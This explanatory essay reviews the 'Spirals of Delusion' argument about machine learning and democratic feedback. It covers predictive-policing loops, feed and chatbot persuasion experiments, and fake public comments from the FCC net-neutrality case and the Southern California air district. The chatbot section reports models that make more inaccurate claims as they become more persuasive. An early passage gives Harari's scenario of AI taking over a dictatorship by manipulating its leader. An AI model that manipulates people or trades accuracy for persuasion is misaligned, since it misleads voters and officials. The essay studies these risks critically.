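# Jeremy Wallace and co-authors on machine learning's dangers to democracies in "Spirals of Delusion"

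## What the essay says about democracies

*Spirals of Delusion* is an essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace about how artificial intelligence affects governments. The American magazine Foreign Affairs published it on August 31, 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, and printed it in its centennial issue that September. The essay is mainly about machine learning, meaning statistical algorithms that find patterns in data and adjust their predictions according to a score. Farrell, Newman and Wallace asked how this technology changes the information that governments get back about their own decisions, while policy debate at the time was mostly about whether the United States or China would win a race for it. Much of their answer concerns autocracies. They write less about democracies, and they hold some of their claims about them much more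 firmly than others.

Wallace, then at Cornell University and now at Johns Hopkins, studies Chinese politics and the official statistics Chinese leaders use to judge their subordinates. In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) found that the gap between reported GDP growth and electricity growth in Chinese provinces widens in years when the provincial leadership changes, which is consistent with officials inflating GDP, the more politically sensitive figure. The essay is joint work, so its claims can't be attributed to Wallace alone. Before the collaboration, Farrell had published a version of part of the argument in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine* (2019), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, and called it "no more than a plausible conjecture".

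Farrell's motive for the essay was to argue against a well-known thesis of the historian Yuval Noah Harari, though he says he cannot speak for his co-authors (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) argued that AI "may soon swing the pendulum" toward dictatorship. He described democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships gather both at the center. In the twentieth century the center could not process everything it gathered, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. He thought machine learning might remove that handicap, because algorithms improve with more data and a dictatorship can pool the records of a billion people without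 regard for their privacy. He also feared that software could press voters' "emotional buttons" so well that elections would survive only as a facade.

Farrell and colleagues doubt both parts of this, because they think a dictator's data are too distorted for the plan to work and see no good evidence that machine learning can control minds. Harari has since moved closer to their view, though for a different reason. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he says dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by AI, because the AI would only have to manipulate one paranoid person at the top.

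### Government as a feedback loop

Feedback here means information about a decision's effects that returns to whoever made it and can change their next decision. "Spirals of Delusion" takes the idea from cybernetics, the study of systems that use such information to steer themselves, and applies it to states.

In a democracy, the loop starts when a government adopts a policy, such as a new fuel tax. People feel the effects and report on them through two channels, which Wallace and his co-authors call votes and voices. Votes are elections, in which the public in effect scores its leaders. Voices are other forms of public expression, such as protest, press criticism and comments to officials. The government then keeps, repairs or drops the policy, or loses office to a party that promised to change or drop it, and the cycle starts again. Ministers can learn which policy failed from a protest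 or a newspaper investigation, but not from a vote, which is a single verdict on everything the government has done.

Wallace's earlier article gives an example of the same mechanism. Wallace argues that leaders in a democracy would also like to publish flattering economic figures, but voters experience the economy firsthand and a free press can check the figures. False figures are therefore more likely to be exposed than they would be under a dictatorship.

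Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that democratic feedback works poorly. Voters may understand little about politics and may punish a government for things outside its control. Politicians misread what the public wants. The opposition has reasons to lie and exaggerate, campaigns cost money, and some of the real decisions happen in private. Media outlets may be biased, or may care more about entertaining people than informing them. Farrell and colleagues claim only that feedback, despite these faults, makes learning possible. They argue that machine learning makes this already poor feedback less reliable, but they don't measure how poor it was before.

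### How a machine-learning loop works

Commercial machine learning follows a similar cycle, with software in place of officials. The essay's example is YouTube, which uses a recommendation algorithm, a machine-learning system that chooses which videos a user sees. YouTube's engineers first choose an objective function, a mathematical rule for scoring outcomes. Because YouTube earns money from advertising, the score rises with engagement, or how much a user watches. The algorithm predicts which video will keep a given user watching and shows it. The user watches or leaves, and the algorithm compares the result with its prediction, updates its model of the user and predicts again, with little or no human involvement.

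Suppose the algorithm predicts that a user will watch video A for six minutes and video B for four. It shows A, and the user leaves after one minute. The estimate for A drops, so the algorithm shows B next time. It scores videos only on engagement, not on whether they are true or good for the viewer. It also learns directly only from the videos it shows, so it got no new evidence about B while it was showing A.

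### Self-reinforcing bias

That last feature can turn an ordinary error into a lasting one. The essay starts with a simple case, a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned from résumés human recruiters had already judged and discriminated against women, as the recruiters had. Such a bias becomes self-reinforcing when it also shapes the data that people later use to check it, so that the data seem to confirm it.

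"Spirals of Delusion" gives an example from policing, which it credits to the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. If officials used machine learning to decide where to send police, it could send more officers to neighborhoods with high arrest rates, including those whose residents the police already treat with prejudice. Those officers could make more arrests, which would go back into the algorithm as evidence.

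In an invented example, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police have 100 patrols and, out of habit, start with 60 in North and 40 in South. Each patrol makes two arrests a month in either district, so the first month produces 120 arrests in North and 80 in South. Software then divides the next month's patrols in proportion to arrests. North had 60 percent of the arrests, so it gets 60 patrols again.

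Let *p* be North's share of patrols, and let *a* and *b* be the arrests per patrol in North and South. Next month's share is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When *a* equals *b*, this reduces to *p*, so the police keep whatever split they began with. More data does not help. After ten years, the files hold 14,400 arrests in North and 9,600 in South, with the same split every month. A survey asking a random sample of residents whether they have been victims of crime would reveal the mistake at once, because their answers do not depend on where the police patrolled.

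In this example the error persists but does not grow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a small real difference between districts is enough to make it grow. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn with balls of two colors, one for each district's recorded crime. A ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. When crime is equal, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend only on the starting balls. An urn that starts with 60 and 40 will end up around 60 percent, give or take about five points, even though the districts have the same amount of crime. When an officer's visit turns up crime 10 percent of the time in one district and 11 percent in the other, the model eventually sends the officer to the second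 district almost every time, although the fair split would be about 48 to 52.

Calls from residents reduce the problem, since people phone the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If residents' reports carry half the weight in the data, the 10 percent district gets about 46 percent of patrols, close to its fair share, and if they carry a tenth, it gets about 38 percent. Even a modest amount of outside information therefore corrects much of the error, though never all of it. The formula assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

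Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use derived from a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, while estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. They then ran a commercial forecasting algorithm, PredPol, on the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal. The targeting result comes from a simulation, and the local drug-use estimates rely on national data. Still, no one could have found the discrepancy between arrests and estimated drug use from the arrest records alone.

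More recent work suggests that machine learning is less likely to be the root cause. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. The predictive systems produced feedback loops, but so did hot-spot policing, an older method that uses simple statistics to send officers where past crime was highest. Over the 300 days, the predictive systems were on average less biased and more accurate than the older method, though their bias grew faster. In some runs the bias was toward over-policing White neighborhoods, the reverse of earlier findings. The loop comes from treating the results of a decision as independent evidence for it, with or without machine learning. Outside information can correct the error only to the extent that it doesn't have the same bias. Semsar and colleagues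 describe research on Bogotá in which victims' reports were uneven, so forecasts missed crime in districts where people seldom report it.

### How strong each claim is

Readers have not always kept the authors' hedges. A columnist previewing the essay in MediaPost's *The Decline Of Western Civilization, Optimized* wrote that, according to the authors, AI would accelerate the decline of democracy "on steroids". What Farrell and colleagues wrote about democracies is more mixed:

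| Subject | Claim | The authors' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | Machine learning reshapes the online world in ways that promote division | "may" |
| Disinformation | It generates convincing fake speech at scale | "will certainly" |
| Online comment systems | They fail, because they ask for little proof that a commenter is a real person | "almost certainly doomed" |
| Extreme videos | People with no prior interest follow recommendations toward them | "unlikely" |
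| Mass mind control | Machine learning hollows out democracy by this means | "no good evidence" |
| Democratic feedback as a whole | AI disrupts it, but plays a much smaller part than many suggest | "some evidence" |

The firmest prediction in "Spirals of Delusion" is that there will be more disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread in order to deceive. Wallace and his co-authors don't claim that it will change many minds, and they give reasons to doubt it: despite enormous investment, algorithms are not very good at getting people to choose one product over a nearly identical one, and political convictions are probably harder to shift than shopping habits.

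These two positions are compatible because the authors expect fake speech to harm a democracy even if it persuades no voters, since officials who read it can no longer tell what citizens want. Comment systems are the clearest case. Earlier fake comments about net neutrality had been easy to spot because so many were nearly identical. The authors warned that a large language model, a machine-learning system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write fluently on request, could produce 20,000 different comments in the style of swing voters. The agency would then be misinformed about what those voters think. In 2022 the authors had in mind GPT-3 and the newly released open model Bloom.

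The essay is not quite consistent about how much has already happened. Near the start, the authors state flatly that machine learning "is disrupting" votes and voices, but later they write only of "some evidence" and play down AI's role. The later passage is the better guide to their view because it deals with the evidence directly. Some of their claims are also easier to test than others. Almost any result would be consistent with "may increase polarization", but one could check whether a comment system still gives officials usable information.

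Self-reinforcing errors occur in both democracies and autocracies, but in a democracy, a group harmed by a biased hiring algorithm can see the pattern, protest and seek redress "with some chance of success". In an autocracy, algorithms have the same biases as officials and criticism is dangerous, so the people with the power to correct the bias will probably not see it.

Farrell and colleagues reject the idea that democracies should respond to this asymmetry by letting their autocratic rivals blunder or by feeding them false data. They warn that bad data and "crazy beliefs" might leak from autocracies into democracies, and that an autocrat's terrible decisions could have unpredictable consequences for democratic countries. They call for shared international rules on AI, and note that different parts of the Chinese state already disagreed about how to regulate it, with some at least implicitly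 aware of the dangers to the government itself. They write that broad principles "might help" spread knowledge of the political risks, but do not say which body would draft the principles or how anyone would enforce them.

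## Whether algorithms and AI-written messages change what voters think

Farrell and colleagues had two reasons for doubting that machine learning changes many minds. The first was research suggesting that recommendation algorithms do not alter what people look for, though they noted that leaks from Facebook suggested otherwise. The second was that algorithms had a weak record of selling products. Researchers have since tested both ideas in large experiments.

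The answer depends partly on what the researchers measure. Policy disagreement is a difference of opinion about what a government does, such as setting a minimum wage. Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the other party, and it can grow between people whose policy views are fairly close. Disinformation is a kind of message, so a campaign can spread a lot of it without changing anyone's opinion.

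### Video recommendations and feeds

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some participants got a balanced menu, with two videos from each side, while others got a slanted one, with three of the four on the same side as the video they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

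The slanted menu changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost every effect on policy views was too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments, were 0.03 and 0.05. The opening video did shift moderates' opinions slightly when a slanted menu followed, so the method could detect a change. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues played fixed sequences of videos instead of letting people choose. Sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at one level.

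These results support the essay's doubts, but only for short sessions with recommendations that were not personalized to participants' tastes.

A longer experiment found something different. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters were already using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

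People new to the algorithmic feed moved to the right in their political opinions. Compared with similar users who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average user to roughly the 55th percentile of the comparison group. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no change in opinion.

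The accounts people followed probably explain this asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organizations. People who were new to the algorithm began following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that after the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would contain 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so switching the algorithm off would not have removed the extra conservative posts.

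This weakens the essay's first premise. The algorithm introduced people to accounts they then chose to follow, so it changed what they looked for later. Each new follow also gives the algorithm more data to learn from, which could strengthen the effect. But the shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, so the algorithm may mainly have influenced people who were already sympathetic. The experiment provides little evidence on whether people with no prior interest drift toward extreme material. Users who had picked the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and the evidence on feed content comes only from participants who ran a browser extension. The experiment covered only one platform, X, under one owner in 2023.

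Affective polarization did change in a third experiment. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A large language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days of ordinary use, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down one group's feeds and adding extra ones to another group's. Each group had a control group with unchanged feeds.

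Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. According to Northeastern Global News, the researchers avoided removing posts in case people saw it as censorship. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

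The design of a feed can change how people feel about the other party, but it doesn't follow that X's own ranking makes them more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues cut one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent, which probably changed how much of that content people saw far more than switching between X's two feeds would. They also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and that moving them up or down the feed made no detectable difference to the time people spent on X. These findings don't fit well with the common theory that platforms spread hostility because it keeps people watching. The essay's use of "may" still seems about right for polarization.

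All three trials were short, and years of exposure could have a larger effect. A few susceptible users could also change a great deal without moving the average. Liu and colleagues add that video makers respond to incentives. If an algorithm rewards angry videos, people will make more of them, but an experiment that reshuffles existing videos can't capture this. A trial on scattered individuals also can't show what happens when an algorithm changes for everyone at once, including a person's friends and the politicians they follow. Trials in which people leave a platform have sometimes found political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which leaving Facebook reduced polarization.

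### Conversations with chatbots

The essay's second premise came from experience with advertising and product recommendations. Unlike a chatbot, these can't reply to each objection as it comes up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots persuade people. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again.

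Opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people by about 10 points, while a 200-word message written by the same model shifted them by about 7. A month later, around 40 percent of the conversations' effect remained, or about four points.

Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. That supports what Farrell and his co-authors thought of Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that some people credited with winning the 2016 election for Trump through personality profiles. They considered its methods standard and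 of limited use.

However, the more persuasive models were often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when the researchers told it to use information. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The errors look more like a side effect of packing in as many claims as possible than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

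In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates instead of issues. Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Science in Poland reports that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him. David Rand, who worked on both chatbot studies, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

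Scientific American also reports that many participants still felt persuaded a month later. The chatbots relied on facts and evidence, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary in Nature, which also published the study, Vargiu and Nai warn that the inaccuracies occurred despite instructions to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not be the same in real politics.

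These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can barely move political opinions. They don't show whether political opinions are harder to change than shopping choices, because neither study compared the two. They are consistent with the essay's narrower point that closely held beliefs resist change. Opinions on Hackenburg's 707 issues moved more than twice as far as American presidential preferences did, and those issues probably included many that few people feel strongly about. But the studies used different methods in different countries, so the comparison is rough.

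The models in both studies are also old now. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed mainly in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so new training methods could matter more than computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggested that AI might come to surpass even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has now surpassed them, at least in writing.

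### From experiments to elections

Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of political communication, is less worried than many others about AI persuasion. In an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she said that AI might make text almost free to produce, but people's attention would still be limited. In a real election, many candidates and parties would use the same tools to compete for that attention. She was therefore not sure that the effects seen in experiments would show up in turnout or in how people vote. She was speaking about such experiments in general and offered no election data.

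Her point about attention is strong, and Hackenburg and colleagues make it too. Their participants were paid survey-takers, and it is unclear how many voters would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If 2 percent of the electorate did, and each moved three points toward the candidate, the average across all voters would move by 0.06 points. If 40 percent of that shift lasted until election day, about 0.02 points would remain. A campaign would have to reach far more people to change the result of anything but an extremely close race.

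Whether rival campaigns cancel each other out depends on how evenly matched they are. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model, so a poor campaign might keep up with a rich one. But a company with better training methods could keep them for itself or for a favored candidate. Even if the campaigns cancelled each other out exactly, they would harm voters by exposing them to false claims from both sides.

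None of these experiments counted actual votes, and all came before the US midterms of November 2026, so they can't show whether AI disinformation changed any result there. Evidence on votes from earlier elections is thin as well. Gauthier and colleagues describe a trial in which people left Facebook during the 2020 US election. Leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

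Pan is more concerned that people will come to rely on a few AI models for their knowledge of the world, which would give whoever controls those models a great deal of influence. Such reliance could also mislead people when nobody intends to deceive them, because the chatbots in Hackenburg's experiments made inaccurate claims even when they weren't told to make things up.

Such errors could damage elections as a source of feedback more directly than persuasion does, even though they are not disinformation. If a chatbot gave a voter the wrong registration deadline, the voter would lose their vote without having changed their mind about anything. Chatbots could also pass on deliberate falsehoods. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who took part in the interview with Pan, said that Russia has been putting up websites in the hope that AI developers will collect them as training data.

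### Groups instead of individual voters

The experiments on feeds and chatbots all measure changes in individuals. In *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han argue that it is better to study groups. They mainly criticize research on how AI could help randomly chosen citizens deliberate, but their argument applies to persuasion experiments too. They think people usually work out their politics as members of families, churches, unions, parties and movements, rather than alone.

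Farrell and Han call such a group a public if its members recognize a shared problem and act on it together. Feedback between what the members want and what the group as a whole believes holds it together. Their main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centers, child-care providers and Black barbershops. In 2022, the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights. The coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, its Black barbershops and parts of its rural base supported the ruling. The coalition stayed together, though a survey of its members' opinions would have suggested it was about to split. Farrell and Han attribute this to years of regular meetings in which its leaders had practiced negotiating with one another. In 2023, the coalition helped pass a large package of social legislation through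 a state Senate with a one-vote majority.

Farrell and Han worry that AI will make it cheaper for campaigns to skip the work of organizing. With microtargeting, a campaign sends each small group of voters its own message. This might win an election, but the winning voters would have no ties to each other and could split over the first issue they disagreed on. This could happen even if tailored messages aren't especially persuasive, as long as campaigns believe in them enough to spend less on organizing.

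The evidence for this is slight so far. The account of ISAIAH comes from its former executive director, and Farrell and Han acknowledge that its experience is unusual. They also note that strong groups are not always good for democracy, since civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power. They leave open whether algorithms radicalize people. Leaked discussions from social media companies suggest that they do, but much of the research attributes exposure to radical content to demand for it. They also mention ways AI might help, such as chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

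They describe this as a research agenda, which would need different measurements from those in the feed and chatbot experiments. Researchers would have to follow groups over time to see whether members still bargain with each other after a disagreement and whether rival groups still accept losing an election. They would also have to check how accurately members see their own group, because AI agents posing as supporters could distort that view without changing any real member's mind.

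## Fake comments, letters and survey answers

Farrell and colleagues expected fake speech to mislead officials even if it didn't change voters' opinions. Voters judge a government at elections only every few years. In between, officials learn what people want from polls, public meetings, letters and written comments on proposed rules. Letters and comments are useful because they come from the people who care most about an issue. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the effort of writing a letter has long been a sign that its subject matters to the writer. Many differently worded letters therefore suggested that many people had each made that effort.

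AI removes most of the effort of faking letters, which makes their volume and variety much weaker evidence of public concern. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that residents care about a new rule and that hardly any do. If they care, there is a 90 percent chance that a flood of varied letters arrives. If they don't, there is a 5 percent chance that someone fakes one. An official who sees the letters can then be about 95 percent sure that residents care. If cheap text raises the chance of a fake flood to 60 percent, the official can be only 60 percent sure. This also hurts people who write genuine letters, because the official trusts their letters less even when nobody has faked any.

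Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar argument in 2021 in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*. "Spirals of Delusion" made it more specific by predicting 20,000 machine-written comments. Both pieces started from the same scandal.

### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadband, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press story by Arbel (2021).

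The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes, at roughly 50 cents each. The money went to lead generators, companies that collect the contact details of possible customers. They copied names and addresses they already held and said these people had agreed to take part. One company used details stolen in a data breach. Internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

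Even more of the fake comments supported net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* recounts that a 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, using invented identities. Another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators could not identify. Farrell and colleagues mention only the industry's campaign, but anyone counting comments would have been misled about how much support each side had.

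The fake comments were detectable because so many repeated the same text. Kreps and Kriner report in their Brookings article that only 6 percent of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. Each of those seven therefore appeared more than a million times on average. Identical wording doesn't prove fraud, since real supporters often sign form letters, but it helped investigators decide where to look. Kreps and Kriner say the government "foiled" the attempt because the technology was so crude. That overstates the government's success, because the FCC repealed the rules in 2017, four years before the Attorney General's report came out in 2021.

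### AI letters to state legislators

Kreps and Kriner ran an early test of whether AI could avoid this giveaway. In 2020 they asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on them, and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators. They assumed a busy office would ignore a letter that looked robotic, so they compared how often each kind got a reply.

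Legislators answered the AI letters only about 2 percentage points less often than letters written by people. There was no clear difference on gun control, health and education, but the gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI letters contained obvious mistakes. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, and at least one legislator noticed.

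A reply shows that an office took a letter seriously, but not that the letter changed a vote. Each legislator got only four or five emails, so the experiment tested individual letters rather than a flood of them. Newer models make fewer mistakes like the one about Rebecca Johnson, so the gap would probably be smaller now.

### The Southern California air district

The closest real case to the essay's prediction came in June 2025, when the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted on rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance and aimed to sell more electric heat pumps. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments. This one attracted more than 20,000 in opposition, the same number as in the essay's prediction, and the board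 rejected the rules 7 to 5.

The comments came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, calls the comments AI-generated in its headline, but its text says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI to write these comments, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports both his denial and the doubts of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules.

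It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to the use of their names. The district's staff contacted 172 of them, and five replied. Two said they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, which is unlikely, the true share of unauthorized letters could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The district called the result inconclusive. Its staff had other reasons for suspicion, according to Takemura. Several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address, and another message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

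Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said they made "a massive difference", but he has an interest in saying so. The board was also under a lot of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge. About 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the rules. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that they were.

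Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the business group Bay Area Council paid a software company that uses AI, which sent at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, adds that regulators' staff then recommended a year's delay, and that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 during the campaign, though neither would explain what the money was for. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, notes that at least ten emails in a campaign there were sent under people's names without their consent. Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents they wrote to knew nothing about them. The Society of Environmental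 Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several American communities "inundated with seemingly fake public feedback" against renewable energy.

### Stolen names, AI drafts and organized campaigns

People call several different things "fake" in these disputes. A comment under a stolen or invented name does the most direct damage, because it leads officials to believe that a resident holds a view when that resident doesn't exist or may hold the opposite view. This happens whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so the 2017 comments corrupted feedback without any language model.

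A resident who asks a chatbot for a letter, reads it and sends it under her own name has told officials what she thinks, and she might not have written otherwise. Officials learn less about how strongly she feels, because the letter took her only a minute. They should also be careful with its details, since the chatbot may have supplied a false statistic or an experience she never had. In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, a mostly worried essay, Kreps and Kriner (2023) also say that help with a letter to an official could bolster civic engagement.

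Organized campaigns of real supporters are much older than AI. Clevinger says his company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If all 20,000 letters were genuine, about 4 percent of those people agreed to write. The board would have learned that the rules had thousands of real opponents, but not what the other 96 percent thought. Such a campaign misleads officials if they treat its letters as a sample of public opinion, or if the organizers hide who is paying. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid for his campaign.

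Consent separates these cases, but it can be hard to establish. Someone might tick a box on a petition, forget about it, and never see the letter a company later sends in their name. The lead generators in 2017 also claimed to have people's agreement. A sensible test is whether the named person saw the message, or at least knew its contents, and approved it before it went out.

### Survey answers

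Officials who distrust their mail can turn to polls. In 2023, Kreps and Kriner considered polls mostly immune to AI manipulation, "at least for now". Critics have since argued that language models can pass the checks survey companies use to catch fraud while answering as a human would. Improve the News' *Studies* lists this argument among those made by people worried about AI in politics.

If the critics are right, a poll is an easier target than a comment system because it collects fewer responses. If 1,000 people answered an online poll and split evenly between two candidates, 40 fake answers for one of them would raise that candidate's share to 51.9 percent, a lead of almost four points. The danger is greatest in surveys that let anyone sign up to answer for money. A pollster who picks addresses at random and contacts the residents is much harder to fool, but that method costs more.

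### Whether comment systems are doomed

Four years after Farrell and colleagues called online comment systems "almost certainly doomed", agencies still run them, though some are changing how they work. The South Coast district is considering using a secure portal and requiring people to verify they are human. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* also describes a California bill, SB 1159, that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced it in February 2026, arguing that public comment depends on "some friction, some effort".

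Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, which handles appeals over requests for environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email in April. People must now use the post or a web form that limits the number of words. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes an official who worried that staff were "at risk of missing something" in long AI-written appeals. The problem is real applicants who send too much text, some of it wrong. The office says it has no evidence of automated appeals, and the case doesn't involve comments on policy.

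Each of these measures has a weakness. Planners quoted by Planning Magazine suggest asking for a ZIP code, which is easy for residents, but a contractor with a list of stolen names and addresses has the ZIP codes too. A message asking the named person to confirm would work better, provided the address on file is theirs. Software that detects AI writing checks how a comment was written, when what matters is who sent it. Kreps and Kriner reported accuracy of close to 90 percent for such tools. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 comments are AI-written and the software is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 1,800 of them and also flag 1,800 that people wrote themselves. Many of the AI-written comments it caught might come from residents who had approved every word. SB 1159 could have the same problem if agencies judged comments by how they were written.

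Stricter checks also keep some people out. Kelly Hickler of the American Planning Association points out that online comments opened the process to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. Officials at the Irish office were concerned that checks would exclude applicants who are not "tech savvy". Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club fears a "race to the bottom", in which AI comments make all comments less credible and the new safeguards discourage real people from writing.

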